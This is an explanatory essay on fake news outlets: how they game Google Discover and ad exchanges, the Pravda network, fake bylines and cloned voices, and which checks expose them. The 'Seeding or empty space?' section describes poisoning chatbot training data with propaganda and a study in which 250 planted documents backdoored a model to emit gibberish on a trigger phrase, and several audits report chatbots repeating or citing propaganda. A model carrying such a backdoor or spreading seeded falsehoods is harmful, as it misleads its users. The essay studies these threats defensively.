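When someone does identify a network, Google can act quickly. BuzzFeed News' *These “Canadian” Websites and Facebook Pages Are Actually Run From Overseas* describes more than a dozen supposedly Canadian news sites with invented staff, connected to a larger group of roughly 50 sites that used at least 85 fake author photographs. Google had been listing these sites in Google News and paying them through AdSense, its advertising service for websites. It removed the network from both only after the reporters contacted it.

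### Why Discover was easier to fool

Ordinary search gave the South Florida Standard few readers. Google Discover, by contrast, is a feed that predicts which articles a particular person will open. Google considers any page in its index that meets the feed's policies, so publishers do not have to apply.

Jordaan reports Jean-Marc Manach's figures for France in the summer of 2025. AI-generated sites made up almost 20% of the 1,000 news sites that Discover recommended most and a third of the 120 technology sites that Google News recommended most. Three-quarters of visitors to the leading AI-generated sites were aged 50 or over.

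Publishing more articles helps in such a system. Manach saw one bylined journalist "publish" 500 articles a day, including several versions of the same story, to improve the odds that Discover or Microsoft's MSN portal would pick one. If each article had an independent 1% chance of being picked, a reporter who wrote two articles a day would have about a 2% chance of getting at least one into the feed. With 500 articles, the chance would be more than 99%. The operator can then see which stories succeeded and produce more like them.

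Manach also told Jordaan he thinks people spent longer on some deceptive articles because they were scrutinising them and writing complaints, and that Google's software treated the extra time as a sign of interest. This is an informed guess, because he can't see Google's calculations. But any system that rewards attention will have trouble distinguishing readers who are interested from those who don't believe the article. Some of the articles falsely accused supermarkets of selling carcinogenic meat or food washed in bleach, which would also hold a worried reader's attention.

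Manach identifies such sites mainly from other evidence: how many articles an author publishes and at what hours, whether the author exists, who owns the domain, and which other sites use the same advertising account. Google has most of this information, and it has better records of its own advertising accounts than any journalist does. So the failure in Discover happened at least partly because Google didn't use evidence it already had.

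### How a chatbot chooses its sources

A chatbot can answer from patterns it learned in training, or it can search the web, read some of the results and write an answer with links. When it searches, its answer depends on what the search returns, and it usually shows the reader a few sources at most.

Business agreements may also affect which outlets a chatbot links to. Poynter (2024) tested ChatGPT's search feature just after its launch, with questions about Florida and the US election. Of the first 100 links, only 32 led to sites whose owners had no deal with OpenAI, and these included blogs, Wikipedia and the candidates' own websites. The largest Florida newspapers barely appeared. OpenAI had said that partners would get no automatic priority, and the test covered only one person's searches on one day. If such deals do act as a signal, a two-person newsroom can hardly obtain one.

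Chatbots differ in the kinds of sources they use. EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub* summarises a July 2026 study by the Berlin research centre Agora Digitale Transformation, which put 675 queries on five topics to five AI systems in Germany. ChatGPT and Perplexity relied mainly on journalism, while Claude, Gemini and Google's AI summaries used more government and civil society sources.

A chatbot can also cite a content farm in place of an honest outlet. Velora, which makes an AI research tool, tested its own product and those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity. According to EU DisinfoLab, all of them sometimes found a correct fact but cited a blog or content farm instead of the original source, at rates ranging from 5% of research briefs to nearly half. The newsroom that established the fact then got neither the visit nor the credit.

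### The Pravda network

Most audits of propaganda in chatbots concern the Pravda network, about 150 sites in dozens of languages. The sites pose as news outlets but mostly republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts from Telegram. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference, exposed part of the network in February 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, has estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone visits the sites, so the project suggested that the intended audience might be software. It called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model).

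In March 2025 NewsGuard published a test of ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the claim in about a third of the 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to a Pravda article.

In a study published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in August 2025, Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 questions to four chatbots and found much lower rates. That October, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group, looked at a wider range of Russian sources, including state broadcasters.

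| Audit | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, each phrased in three ways, to ten chatbots | 34% of answers repeated the claim, and 12% linked to a Pravda article |
| Alyukov and colleagues, August 2025 | 13 questions to four chatbots | 5% of answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to a Pravda site |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, October 2025 | 300 questions in five languages to four chatbots | 18% of answers cited sources linked to the Russian state |
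| Agora Digitale Transformation, July 2026 | 675 queries on five news topics to five AI systems | Claude cited Pravda sites several times |

The rates differ largely because the studies asked different kinds of questions. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts assumed the false claim was true or asked for help spreading it, while the Berlin study asked about the news in general. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found the same effect within a single test: hostile questions produced Russian sources about a quarter of the time, and neutral questions just over a tenth of the time. None of these figures estimates how often an ordinary user will encounter the network, because that would require a sample of questions from real users.

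A chatbot can cite an outlet without endorsing it. In most of the cases that Alyukov and colleagues found, the chatbot mentioned the Pravda site while warning that its claim was disputed or unverified, though a reader might still follow the link.

An older test dealt more directly with invented newspapers. In June 2024, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 19 false stories connected to John Mark Dougan's sites. The chatbots repeated the stories in 32% of answers, sometimes citing his made-up local papers as if they were real. Chatbots have changed a great deal since then, so the test needs repeating with current ones.

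### Seeding or empty space?

The Pravda citations have two main explanations. One is that the operators flood the web so that AI companies will collect their articles as training data, and the models absorb the claims. The other is that a chatbot searches for something that reliable outlets have hardly covered, finds little except Pravda pages, and uses those.

The case for seeding rests partly on motive. Seeding could explain why a network would publish millions of articles that almost nobody reads, and Dougan told a Moscow audience in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. But he runs a different network, and his stated aim doesn't show that seeding works.

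In an experiment published in October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in its input. The number needed hardly changed with the size of the model. These results made seeding look easier than many people had assumed, but nothing else in the training data gave the phrase a competing meaning, whereas a false story about Ukraine's president has to compete with many accurate articles about him.

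Alyukov and colleagues favour the second explanation. In their audit, the models referred to Pravda mostly when asked about subjects that mainstream outlets had barely covered. If the network had influenced the models more generally, they should also have referred to it on well-covered subjects. Their sample was small, and they describe the evidence against grooming as limited.

The citations also favour the second explanation, because a working link to a recent article usually comes from a search the chatbot has just made. Audits that count links are therefore weak evidence about training data. A better test would ask a model the same questions with search on and then off. If a false claim persisted without search, that would point to training; if not, it would point to the search results.

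Both explanations can be true, since someone who publishes on every subject in dozens of languages will fill many gaps, intentionally or not. But they call for different remedies. AI companies can remove known propaganda sites from training data, though this will not help if the chatbot finds the same sites in a live search. Where there are gaps, the chatbot needs to be able to report that it found no reliable source. In either case, its developers should treat 150 Pravda sites as one source, for the reason Douceur gave.

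In June 2026, NewsGuard launched a chatbot that, according to EU DisinfoLab, draws only on the roughly 12,000 outlets NewsGuard's analysts have rated reliable, and shares revenue with them. Like any allowlist, this should keep out the Pravda network, but also honest newsrooms that NewsGuard hasn't rated yet.

### What ads.txt verifies

A commercial content farm attracts readers only to sell advertising. When someone opens a page, software offers the advertising space to an exchange, which runs an auction among advertisers in a fraction of a second. The winning advertiser may never have heard of the site.

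Impostors used to offer ad space under a famous newspaper's web address. In 2017 the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, introduced ads.txt to stop them. A publisher puts this text file on its own site and lists the exchanges that may sell its space, with its account number at each. In a second file, sellers.json, an exchange lists the accounts it pays. *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq, 2022) explains how buyers can compare the two files.

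If the imitation Daily Express offers ad space as the real newspaper, the exchange checks the file on the real newspaper's domain, doesn't find the impostor's account number, and should reject the offer. The owner of the Mapleton Herald, though, passes the check by opening an account and listing it in her own file. The files show who may sell a site's ad space, but not whether the site has reporters.

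Even the seller can be hard to identify. Exchanges may keep an account holder's name confidential, and a publisher with several titles often uses one account for all of them. If the owner of an approved sports site lets the Herald use his account for a share of the income, the Herald will pass every basic check. The industry calls this sharing of an account by unrelated sites "dark pooling". A buyer could reject any site whose address differs from the account holder's, but that would also exclude honest sister titles.

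Vekaria and colleagues found nearly 80,000 cases of pooling of all kinds, and confirmed that misinformation sites used 297 pools across 38 exchanges. Ads from 55 reputable brands, including Microsoft, Nike and Harvard, appeared on those sites. Misinformation sites in at least one dark pool were nearly 20% more likely to attract such brands than those in none. When the researchers contacted the brands, most had not known their ads were there, although several were paying for a service meant to keep their ads off unsuitable pages.

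Many fake news sites don't need to hide in a pool to sell ads. Of 1,044 such sites in research summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 80.8% listed a direct business relationship with Google in their ads.txt files. Some of those entries may be false, because Vekaria and colleagues found that sites sometimes copy other publishers' account numbers to look more respectable. As recently as June 2026, NewsGuard reported ads for Disney, Adobe and Amazon beside invented stories on AI content farms, according to EU DisinfoLab.

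### A network of 340 Facebook pages

*Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues, 2026), a Canadian study, is the best recent account of how fabricated outlets make money. It traces 340 Facebook pages, run mainly from Vietnam and aimed at people in Canada, the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe. The pages posted invented stories about politicians, celebrities and athletes, with links to websites posing as news outlets. Google's advertising systems and other automated exchanges filled those websites with ads.

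From the start of 2025, the pages published 355,296 posts, more than 1,000 each. The busiest day was May 4, 2026, with 3,919 posts. Half the pages had at least 11,000 followers. The posts drew more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares, an average of about 270 per post, though a few very popular posts probably account for much of the total.

The operators created and renamed pages in batches and reused stories with the names changed. One template could be used for politicians from opposing parties, which suggests that the operators cared about clicks and not about who won. The researchers checked 5,894 posts from the pages about Canadian news and found that 54% were false or unsupported. A typical post added a made-up quotation or statistic to a real subject.

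If 54% of the pages' posts are bad, someone who checks three at random has about a 90% chance of finding a bad one (1 − 0.46³). The pages survived because few readers checked, and because Facebook and the advertising exchanges let them continue. CopyCop's sites are much harder to catch by checking a few posts.

In September 2026, CBC and Radio-Canada reporters described the same method in *Vietnamese firm targets Canadians with fake AI news for profit* (Szeto, Yates and colleagues, 2026), which linked a network of pages and websites to one Vietnamese company. Downes (2026) quotes a passage from the investigation that lists ads for fungus medication, the Bank of Montreal and Nova Scotia tourism on the company's sites, so a Canadian province was unknowingly paying to support false news about Canada.

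Lead Stories' *Good Morning Vietspam* (2026) reports that Belgian and Dutch journalists found more than 750 pages aimed at their countries, which published almost a million posts in two years. Some falsely announced the deaths of the Dutch king and the cyclist Eddy Merckx. Many of the pages appeared to belong to a company, BeeUp, whose chief executive agreed to an on-camera interview. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (2026) describes another network, linked to Cambodia, that made money from hatred of immigrants and Muslims. It had more than 500 pages and 39 websites posing as American news outlets.

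### Does cutting off the money work?

Advertising companies can act when someone shows them the problem. In a nine-month experiment, Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq emailed about 1,700 publishers, 644 advertising networks and 635 advertisers about dark pools that involved them (*Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain*, 2024). Of the networks notified, 81.6% fixed pools in their own systems. Emailing publishers was least effective. Emails from academics and activists had similar effects, except that publishers responded better to activists.

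This is encouraging because the networks earn a share of every sale and so have a financial reason to do nothing. But the researchers measured whether a pool disappeared, not whether the low-quality site lost income. An operator may have moved to another account, and an advertiser who can now see the site's name still has to decide to avoid it.

In the earlier example, an operator ran 300 sites that each cost $200 a year and brought in $2,000. Blocking half the advertising would leave a profit of $800 per site, and the operator would give up only if income fell by more than 90%. A partial boycott by well-known brands would probably not cut income that much, since less careful advertisers would buy the space at a lower price, though it would still make fewer people find the business worth entering.

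The history of the Facebook networks also suggests that exposing them achieves little unless they suffer a lasting loss of income. Swedish fact-checkers linked pages to BeeUp in the summer of 2025, and the company was still prominent in the Belgian and Dutch investigation of November 2026. Lead Stories had been writing about similar Vietnamese networks since 2021. In *Celebrity slop*, Silverman (2025) found the hoax pages thriving after Facebook's owner, Meta, relaxed its moderation. One of them got more than 200,000 reactions, comments and shares for a made-up story about two television hosts.

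Removing individual pages does not stop the operators, who can replace them. The Globe Post (2026) reports that a page called AU News Today appeared in February 2026 with Australian political news much like that of pages the news agency AFP had already identified. Euronews' *Banned but still paid* (2026) reports that disinformation accounts kept earning money on Facebook after being banned. Vietnam passed a law in March 2026 that requires companies to label AI-generated content, but it is too early to know whether the law will affect this trade.

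Platforms also check ad buyers less thoroughly than they could. Meta verifies the identity of anyone who declares an ad as political. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy examined fraudulent Facebook ads that targeted Canadians in 2025 and found that most of the buyers had not declared their ads as political and so avoided this stricter check.

Closing an operator's advertising accounts should work better than removing sites or pages. A new domain costs $10, but the operator can't collect advertising money without an account in the name of a person or company that can receive payments. One account often serves many sites, so closing it stops the income from all of them, and the exchange can keep any money it has not yet paid out. The loss L in the earlier formula then grows with the size of the network. The operator can form another company or borrow someone's identity, but either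 takes more effort than registering a domain, and exchanges can check new accounts for the same bank details or sites.

A stricter system could hurt small honest publishers. Vekaria and colleagues point out that some legitimate sites have too few visitors for a large exchange to accept them directly, so they sell their ad space through intermediaries that pool it with other sites' space. An exchange that banned all pools would cut off these sites along with the fake ones. It could instead require intermediaries to name every site in a pool and give each its own account number, which would add some paperwork but let small publishers keep selling.

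None of this would deter an operator funded by a state or a political sponsor, as with Storm-1516 and many pink slime sites, because advertising at most supplements that funding.

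## Which signs depend on people, places and legal liability?

Some reputation signals, like an advertising account, can be traced to someone outside the page, such as a reporter the mayor has met or a publisher a court can order to pay damages. Although software can generate a description of a newsroom in seconds, it can't attend a council meeting as a reporter.

### What a real person costs

The table gives rough annual prices for faking seven of these signs. All the underlying prices are assumptions, including $200 a day for a freelancer and $2,000 for a front man, who lends his name to a business he does not run.

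| Sign | What the operator supplies | One outlet | 100 outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter whom local sources have met | A freelancer one day a week | $10,400 | $1,040,000 |
| Attendance at meetings or courts | A freelancer half a day a month | $1,200 | $120,000 |
| Staffed office | A desk, and someone at it one day a week | $13,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Named publisher who can be sued | A front man | $2,000 | $2,000 |
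| Libel insurance | One policy | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Public accounts | One set of company accounts | $500 | $500 |
| Corrections when challenged | Software that answers complaints | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

In the earlier example, each fake outlet cost $200 a year and brought in $2,000. Paying for a reporter every week would make every outlet unprofitable, but sending someone to one meeting a month would still leave a yearly profit of $600. The first two signs cost an honest newsroom almost nothing extra, but an office may add to its costs, because many small publishers work from home.

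One front man can sign for all 100 outlets, but then anyone who searches for his name can find the whole network. Hiring a different front man for each outlet would cost $200,000. The legal signs are therefore expensive to fake only if somebody compares the outlets.

### How editors caught invented freelancers

Real publications have had to work out whether their own contributors exist. In August 2025 Jacob Furedi, editor of the magazine Dispatch, received a pitch from "Margaux Blanchard" about Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado where investigators supposedly trained with human remains. Furedi could find no such town and asked to see the public records requests that Blanchard claimed to have made. Blanchard replied without addressing the question. Tobitt (2025) reports in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles* that at least six publications had already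 run Blanchard's work, and the writer used those bylines as credentials.

Wired had published one of the articles, about couples who married inside video games. The magazine became suspicious when Blanchard could not supply the details its payment system needed and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor then ran the text through two AI detectors, and both rated it as likely to be human-written. In *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*, Tobitt also quotes an editor to whom Blanchard had sent two academic papers with the real authors' names covered on the first page. The editor admitted that he might have believed Blanchard if he had seen the bylines in well-known titles, so each publication that failed to check made the next one easier to fool.

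Payment details also exposed a columnist at the Mississippi Free Press in April 2026, when the name on an invoice did not match the byline. The opinion editor then found that the writer's social media links were dead and the portrait was AI-generated. At The Local, a Toronto magazine, Nicholas Hune-Brown contacted people quoted in earlier articles by "Victoria Goldiee", and they denied speaking to her. He later reached her by phone and suspected that every answer was a lie. Both cases appear in Tobitt's *AI in journalism* (2026), a running list of such incidents.

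Payment is a good test of identity because a bank has usually checked who owns the account, but it does not help when a contributor wants publicity instead of a fee. *Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake AI-Generated Puppets That Shill Crypto* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes four writers with more than 1,000 articles between them, many promoting cryptocurrencies linked to one publicity firm. None of their publishers could show that the writers were real. A partner in the firm said its employees did not operate the profiles. *Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify journalists exist* (Waugh, 2026) describes four more writers, one of whom listed a consulting company at an address in a New Zealand shopping area where Google Maps showed no such business.

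A long online history doesn't guarantee that a byline can be trusted either. Business Insider removed 38 essays after the Blanchard case, and most of the names on them had left little trace online. But *Digging into the fake Business Insider bylines* (Roush, 2025) reports that one belonged to someone with published books and a Wikipedia article. After the exposure, an X account appeared in Blanchard's name to protest the writer's innocence. Press Gazette's *AI hoaxer, a fake X account and the case of Margaux Blanchard* reports that the person behind the account then claimed to be someone called Andrew Frelon.

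These cases show how editors caught some fakes, but nobody knows how many they missed. *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication* (Ponsford, 2026) reports a survey of more than 200 publishers, editors and journalists, 64% of whom said their publication had no reliable way to check for unauthorised AI use. Press Gazette's tool combines several AI detectors, but Wired's experience suggests that editors should still ring the people quoted.

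An outsider checking a whole outlet never sees its invoices, but can call the people it quotes and ask who interviewed them and whether they met the reporter in person. The professor Acutus quoted, for example, probably could not have described a reporter.

### Real journalists who never agreed to take part

Operators can use real journalists' names instead of inventing people. On July 1, 2025, Storm-1516 published a story about the suicide of a nonexistent surgeon under the name of Audrey Parmentier, a French journalist. Parmentier said the site had been using her name and photograph since March. Daly's *Fake News Flooding Europe?* reports that a false story accusing Moldova's president of embezzlement carried the byline of Radu Dumitrescu, an editor at Romania Insider. Daly writes for a Ukrainian outlet, which has an obvious interest in exposing Russian operations, but Parmentier's denial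 came from Parmentier herself.

A search for either name would have led to a real journalist, as with the old bylines on centraljersey.com. Dumitrescu had often exposed Russian operations, which probably made the false story more convincing. Stealing 100 names is no harder than inventing them. Asking the journalist works as a check if the contact details come from her employer's site rather than the suspicious one. Journalists could make this easier by listing the outlets they write for on a page they control, so that software could compare the list with an outlet's bylines, as it compares both sides' listings in trust.txt.

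Such a list would need regular updating. Waugh (2026), in *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline*, describes a writer whose name stayed in use after they were fired. A reader who had correctly confirmed the byline a year earlier could no longer rely on that check.

### Peace Data's real freelancers

Peace Data claimed to be an independent news organisation, but Facebook linked it to people connected with Russia's Internet Research Agency. Nimmo, François and colleagues concluded in *IRA Again* that all six of the site's supposed staff had AI-generated faces. The site published more than 500 articles in English and 200 in Arabic between February and August 2020. It copied some from other sites and commissioned others from real freelancers, most of them beginners, who did not know who was paying them.

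Wanless and Walters (2020) report in *How Journalists Become an Unwitting Cog in the Influence Machine* that more than twenty journalists were deceived, including Walters herself. The invented editors approached writers through social media and a freelance job site and offered up to $250 an article. One New York writer had just lost a hospitality job in the pandemic. The editors preferred writers who covered the countries they lived in, and asked some to get their articles republished by mainstream outlets.

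A reader who phoned one of these freelancers would have reached a sincere person who had written the article, but would not have uncovered the deception about the editors and the owner. It is more useful to ask a freelancer whether she has ever met anyone who runs the publication, and which company pays her.

Business Insider (2020) reported a rate of $200 an article, at which 500 articles would have cost $100,000. A state can afford that. The risk of exposure may matter more, since, as Nimmo and colleagues point out, every deceived writer becomes a potential witness. Peace Data reached few people before Facebook removed its accounts on September 1, 2020, and its English page had 198 likes.

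Hired writers didn't make the language errors that had exposed earlier Russian sites. A language model now provides fluent English without creating a witness, so an operator has less reason to hire anyone. A front that hires real local reporters may therefore be rarer today, but it would be harder to detect than a site with invented reporters.

### Does local knowledge still give a site away?

The Enfield story on London News North came from Greenwich Time, a Connecticut newspaper, according to Tameez. Any resident of the London borough of Enfield could have noticed that the school in the story was not there. An earlier site with a similar name, North London News, made many more mistakes. In *London news website publishes misleading ‘AI-generated fiction’*, Tobitt found that the site referred to a residents' association that did not seem to exist and a planning chairman who had left the council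 years before. It also credited the Finchley Press, a newspaper that had closed, and a correspondent called Jane Doe.

Both sites probably used cheap software with nobody checking the results. A current model with web access can look up a council's members or identify a source as American, if the operator pays for the extra step. Paul Linford, editor of the trade site HoldtheFrontPage, told Index on Censorship that bad writing had exposed an earlier fake, the Bournemouth Observer, but that he expected AI articles to become harder to spot.

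Suppose a reader checks ten articles per site and finds a glaring local error on 30% of fabricated sites but only 1% of honest ones. Finding an error multiplies the odds that a site is fabricated by 30, while finding none multiplies them by about 0.7 (0.70/0.99). If better software cuts the rate on fabricated sites to 3%, finding an error multiplies the odds by three and finding none hardly changes them. Errors can still expose careless operators, but their absence is already weak evidence that a site is honest, and it is getting weaker.

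Knowledge that nobody has put online should last longer as a test. A reporter who was at last night's council meeting can describe an argument in the corridor before the council publishes its official record. But many councils broadcast their meetings, and software can transcribe a broadcast within minutes. The test therefore works best for events that weren't recorded, though outsiders may struggle to know what happened at those.

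The people who notice such errors are often rival reporters. Hanson (2024) reports in *Reporter caught using artificial intelligence to create fake stories and quotes* that CJ Baker of the Powell Tribune in Wyoming became suspicious of stories by a real reporter at a real competitor, the Cody Enterprise, partly because quotations from the governor and a local prosecutor seemed slightly off. Bert Etling recognised the copied stories on the revived Tidings for a similar reason. A town with no surviving newspaper has nobody in that position, so it is safer to run a fake newspaper there.

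A news site can lack local staff without being deceptive. Patch, an established American network of community sites, grew from 1,200 communities to more than 7,000 in a few months without adding staff, according to GBH's *Local Gannett-owned websites are using AI to help write articles* (2025). In many of those communities, AI alone supplies the newsletters. Readers may reasonably value these newsletters less than a reporter's work, but a known company publishes them.

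### Phone and video calls

An answered phone call used to show that a fake outlet had at least one person willing to spend time pretending to be its staff. Software can now hold that conversation. At an assumed ten cents a minute, answering ten five-minute calls a year for each of 100 outlets would cost $500 a year. The operator doesn't need to imitate a particular person's voice, because the caller doesn't know what an invented editor sounds like.

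Imitating a known person is harder but already practical. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid reported in 2025 that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time, and correctly identified AI-generated voices only about 60% of the time. In April 2025, the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that a researcher with no experience of image manipulation had built a real-time fake face for job interviews in 70 minutes on a five-year-old computer. Both results predate the current generation of models.

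In September 2024 the US senator Ben Cardin joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, Ukraine's former foreign minister. Cardin, who had met the real Kuleba, became suspicious because the caller asked politically loaded questions that seemed out of character, and he ended the call. In a better-known case from that year, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video meeting with imitation colleagues. Police said the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance, so the case is weaker evidence about live imitation.

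Some guides suggest asking the other person on a video call to turn sideways or pass a hand in front of their face, which older face-swapping software handled badly. These tests will probably stop working as the software improves. It is safer to call the person through their employer's switchboard. Someone who rings Le Monde's switchboard and asks for a reporter does not have to judge the voice, because an impostor would have to control the newspaper's phones. This protects journalists with established employers, but an unknown newsroom has no independent switchboard, so somebody has to meet the editor or speak to people who have.

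### Companies, owners and ISSNs

A company register can show that a legal entity exists, when it was formed and who its directors are. Forming a British company costs about £100. For years people could be registered as directors without an identity check, but since November 2025 new directors have had to prove who they are. An operator who forms a company now needs a real person as director, and the register shows that person's other directorships.

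North London News named its owner as Times Intelligence Media Group. Tobitt found no other trace of the company, and the link to its website was broken. Those useful warning signs took minutes to find. But a site can also name a real company that has nothing to do with it, as the revived Tidings apparently did, so the company has to confirm the connection too.

Registers of beneficial owners are meant to identify the people who ultimately own or control a company. Britain's register lists anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes, or with other significant control. If five sponsors each own 20% and none has other significant control, the register lists none of them. A foreign parent company, or a nominee who holds shares for somebody else, can also hide an owner. Even an accurate entry may miss a political donor who pays for coverage without owning any of the company. Small companies'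 accounts often don't help, because these companies can file a short balance sheet that doesn't name their customers.

Access to ownership records also varies. The EU's highest court struck down general public access to ownership registers in 2022. A 2024 directive restores access for people with a legitimate interest, including journalists, and countries had until July 2026 to put that part into law. In the United States, states such as Delaware let companies form without publicly naming their owners. In March 2025, the Treasury dropped a requirement for American companies to report their owners to a federal database, which was never open to the public. The European Media Freedom Act requires news outlets to publish their owners' names, so there is at least a public statement that someone can prove false.

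An International Standard Serial Number (ISSN) is much weaker evidence. It is an eight-digit number that identifies a newspaper, magazine or other continuing publication, so that libraries can tell two titles called the Courier apart. National centres assign the numbers without assessing the journalism, and do so free of charge in countries including Britain and the United States. Someone could get 100 numbers mostly by filling in 100 forms, and a clone can print the real newspaper's number. An ISSN record is useful mainly for comparing the publisher and web address it lists with those on the site.

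### Someone who can be sued

Libel law lets people claim damages for false statements that harm their reputation, but a claimant needs a defendant who can be identified and found and who has assets. If an outlet belongs to a company with £1 in the bank, its owner may lose little more than the company, so L in the earlier formula stays small even if the chance of being caught is high. L is smaller still for John Mark Dougan, who is in Moscow, where a foreign judgment would be very hard to enforce.

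Insurance could be a better sign, because an insurer risks its own money. Before offering cover, it will usually ask who edits the articles, whether a lawyer reviews risky ones and whether anyone has sued the outlet. A false answer can void the policy. But the insurer estimates the likelihood of a claim, and a content farm that rewords school announcements may be a lower risk than a newsroom that investigates the mayor. Policies are also private, so a reader would need the insurer to confirm one.

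Public pressure can work faster than a lawsuit if the publisher is known. Nota, a company that makes AI tools for newsrooms, ran a network of local news sites. After Axios questioned it about copied stories, Nota took the sites down and said they would probably not return (Axios, *AI local news network shuts down after plagiarism found*, 2026). Poynter found more than 70 examples that used work from at least 29 outlets. Nota had customers who could read about this. But an affected publisher said nobody from the company had apologised or explained, and removing a site doesn't correct what its readers already believe.

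North London News had less to lose. One of its two email addresses rejected Tobitt's message and nobody replied from the other. Plymleaks, a site in Plymouth, did reply when the city council said it believed both of the site's bylined writers were AI-generated. One of them, "George Granton", wrote in an article that using pseudonyms would not change whether the facts were accurate. That is true, but a person harmed by an error would still have nobody to hold responsible, and software could have written the reply.

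### Publishers who cannot give their names

Naming a publisher also gives powerful people someone to attack. The Maltese journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia was facing more than 40 libel suits when a car bomb killed her in 2017. In Switzerland, prosecutors are pursuing Lukas Hässig, who runs a small financial news site, under a banking secrecy law that carries up to three years in prison. A report cited by Tameez describes the case as the first of its kind against a journalist. A rule that trusted only outlets with a named owner who can be sued would favour the Mapleton Herald's front man over reporters in danger.

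A known organisation can instead check the people privately and vouch for the outlet in public. In 2015 the Committee to Protect Journalists, an American press freedom group, gave an award to Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently, whose mostly anonymous members reported from the Syrian city while Islamic State controlled it. Islamic State killed several of them, including some who had escaped to Turkey. Outsiders could see from the award that a group with its own reputation to protect took the work seriously, and they didn't need to know every reporter's name.

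A regular vouching scheme would need to publish more than an endorsement, such as the outlet's web address, the date of the check and what the scheme's staff had established. They might report, for example, that two of them had met the editor, seen unpublished reporting material and learned who paid for the site. The funding matters because a sincere editor, like Peace Data's freelancers, may not know who is behind the publication.

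At half a day per outlet, as suggested earlier, checking 100 outlets would take 50 working days. The organisation would have to keep records of whom it had met, to stop one person from posing as the editor of several outlets. These records would be as dangerous as the files behind a vetted domain ending if an outlet's enemies obtained them. The organisation could therefore keep only what it needs to recognise a returning applicant, and store it on an offline computer in a country those enemies can't easily reach.

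The organisation may make mistakes or share its donors' political preferences, so an outlet should be able to choose between several. The arrangement can be much simpler for a village newsletter. The local librarian may already know the teacher who writes it, and could confirm the teacher's identity to a press association without putting the teacher's home address online.
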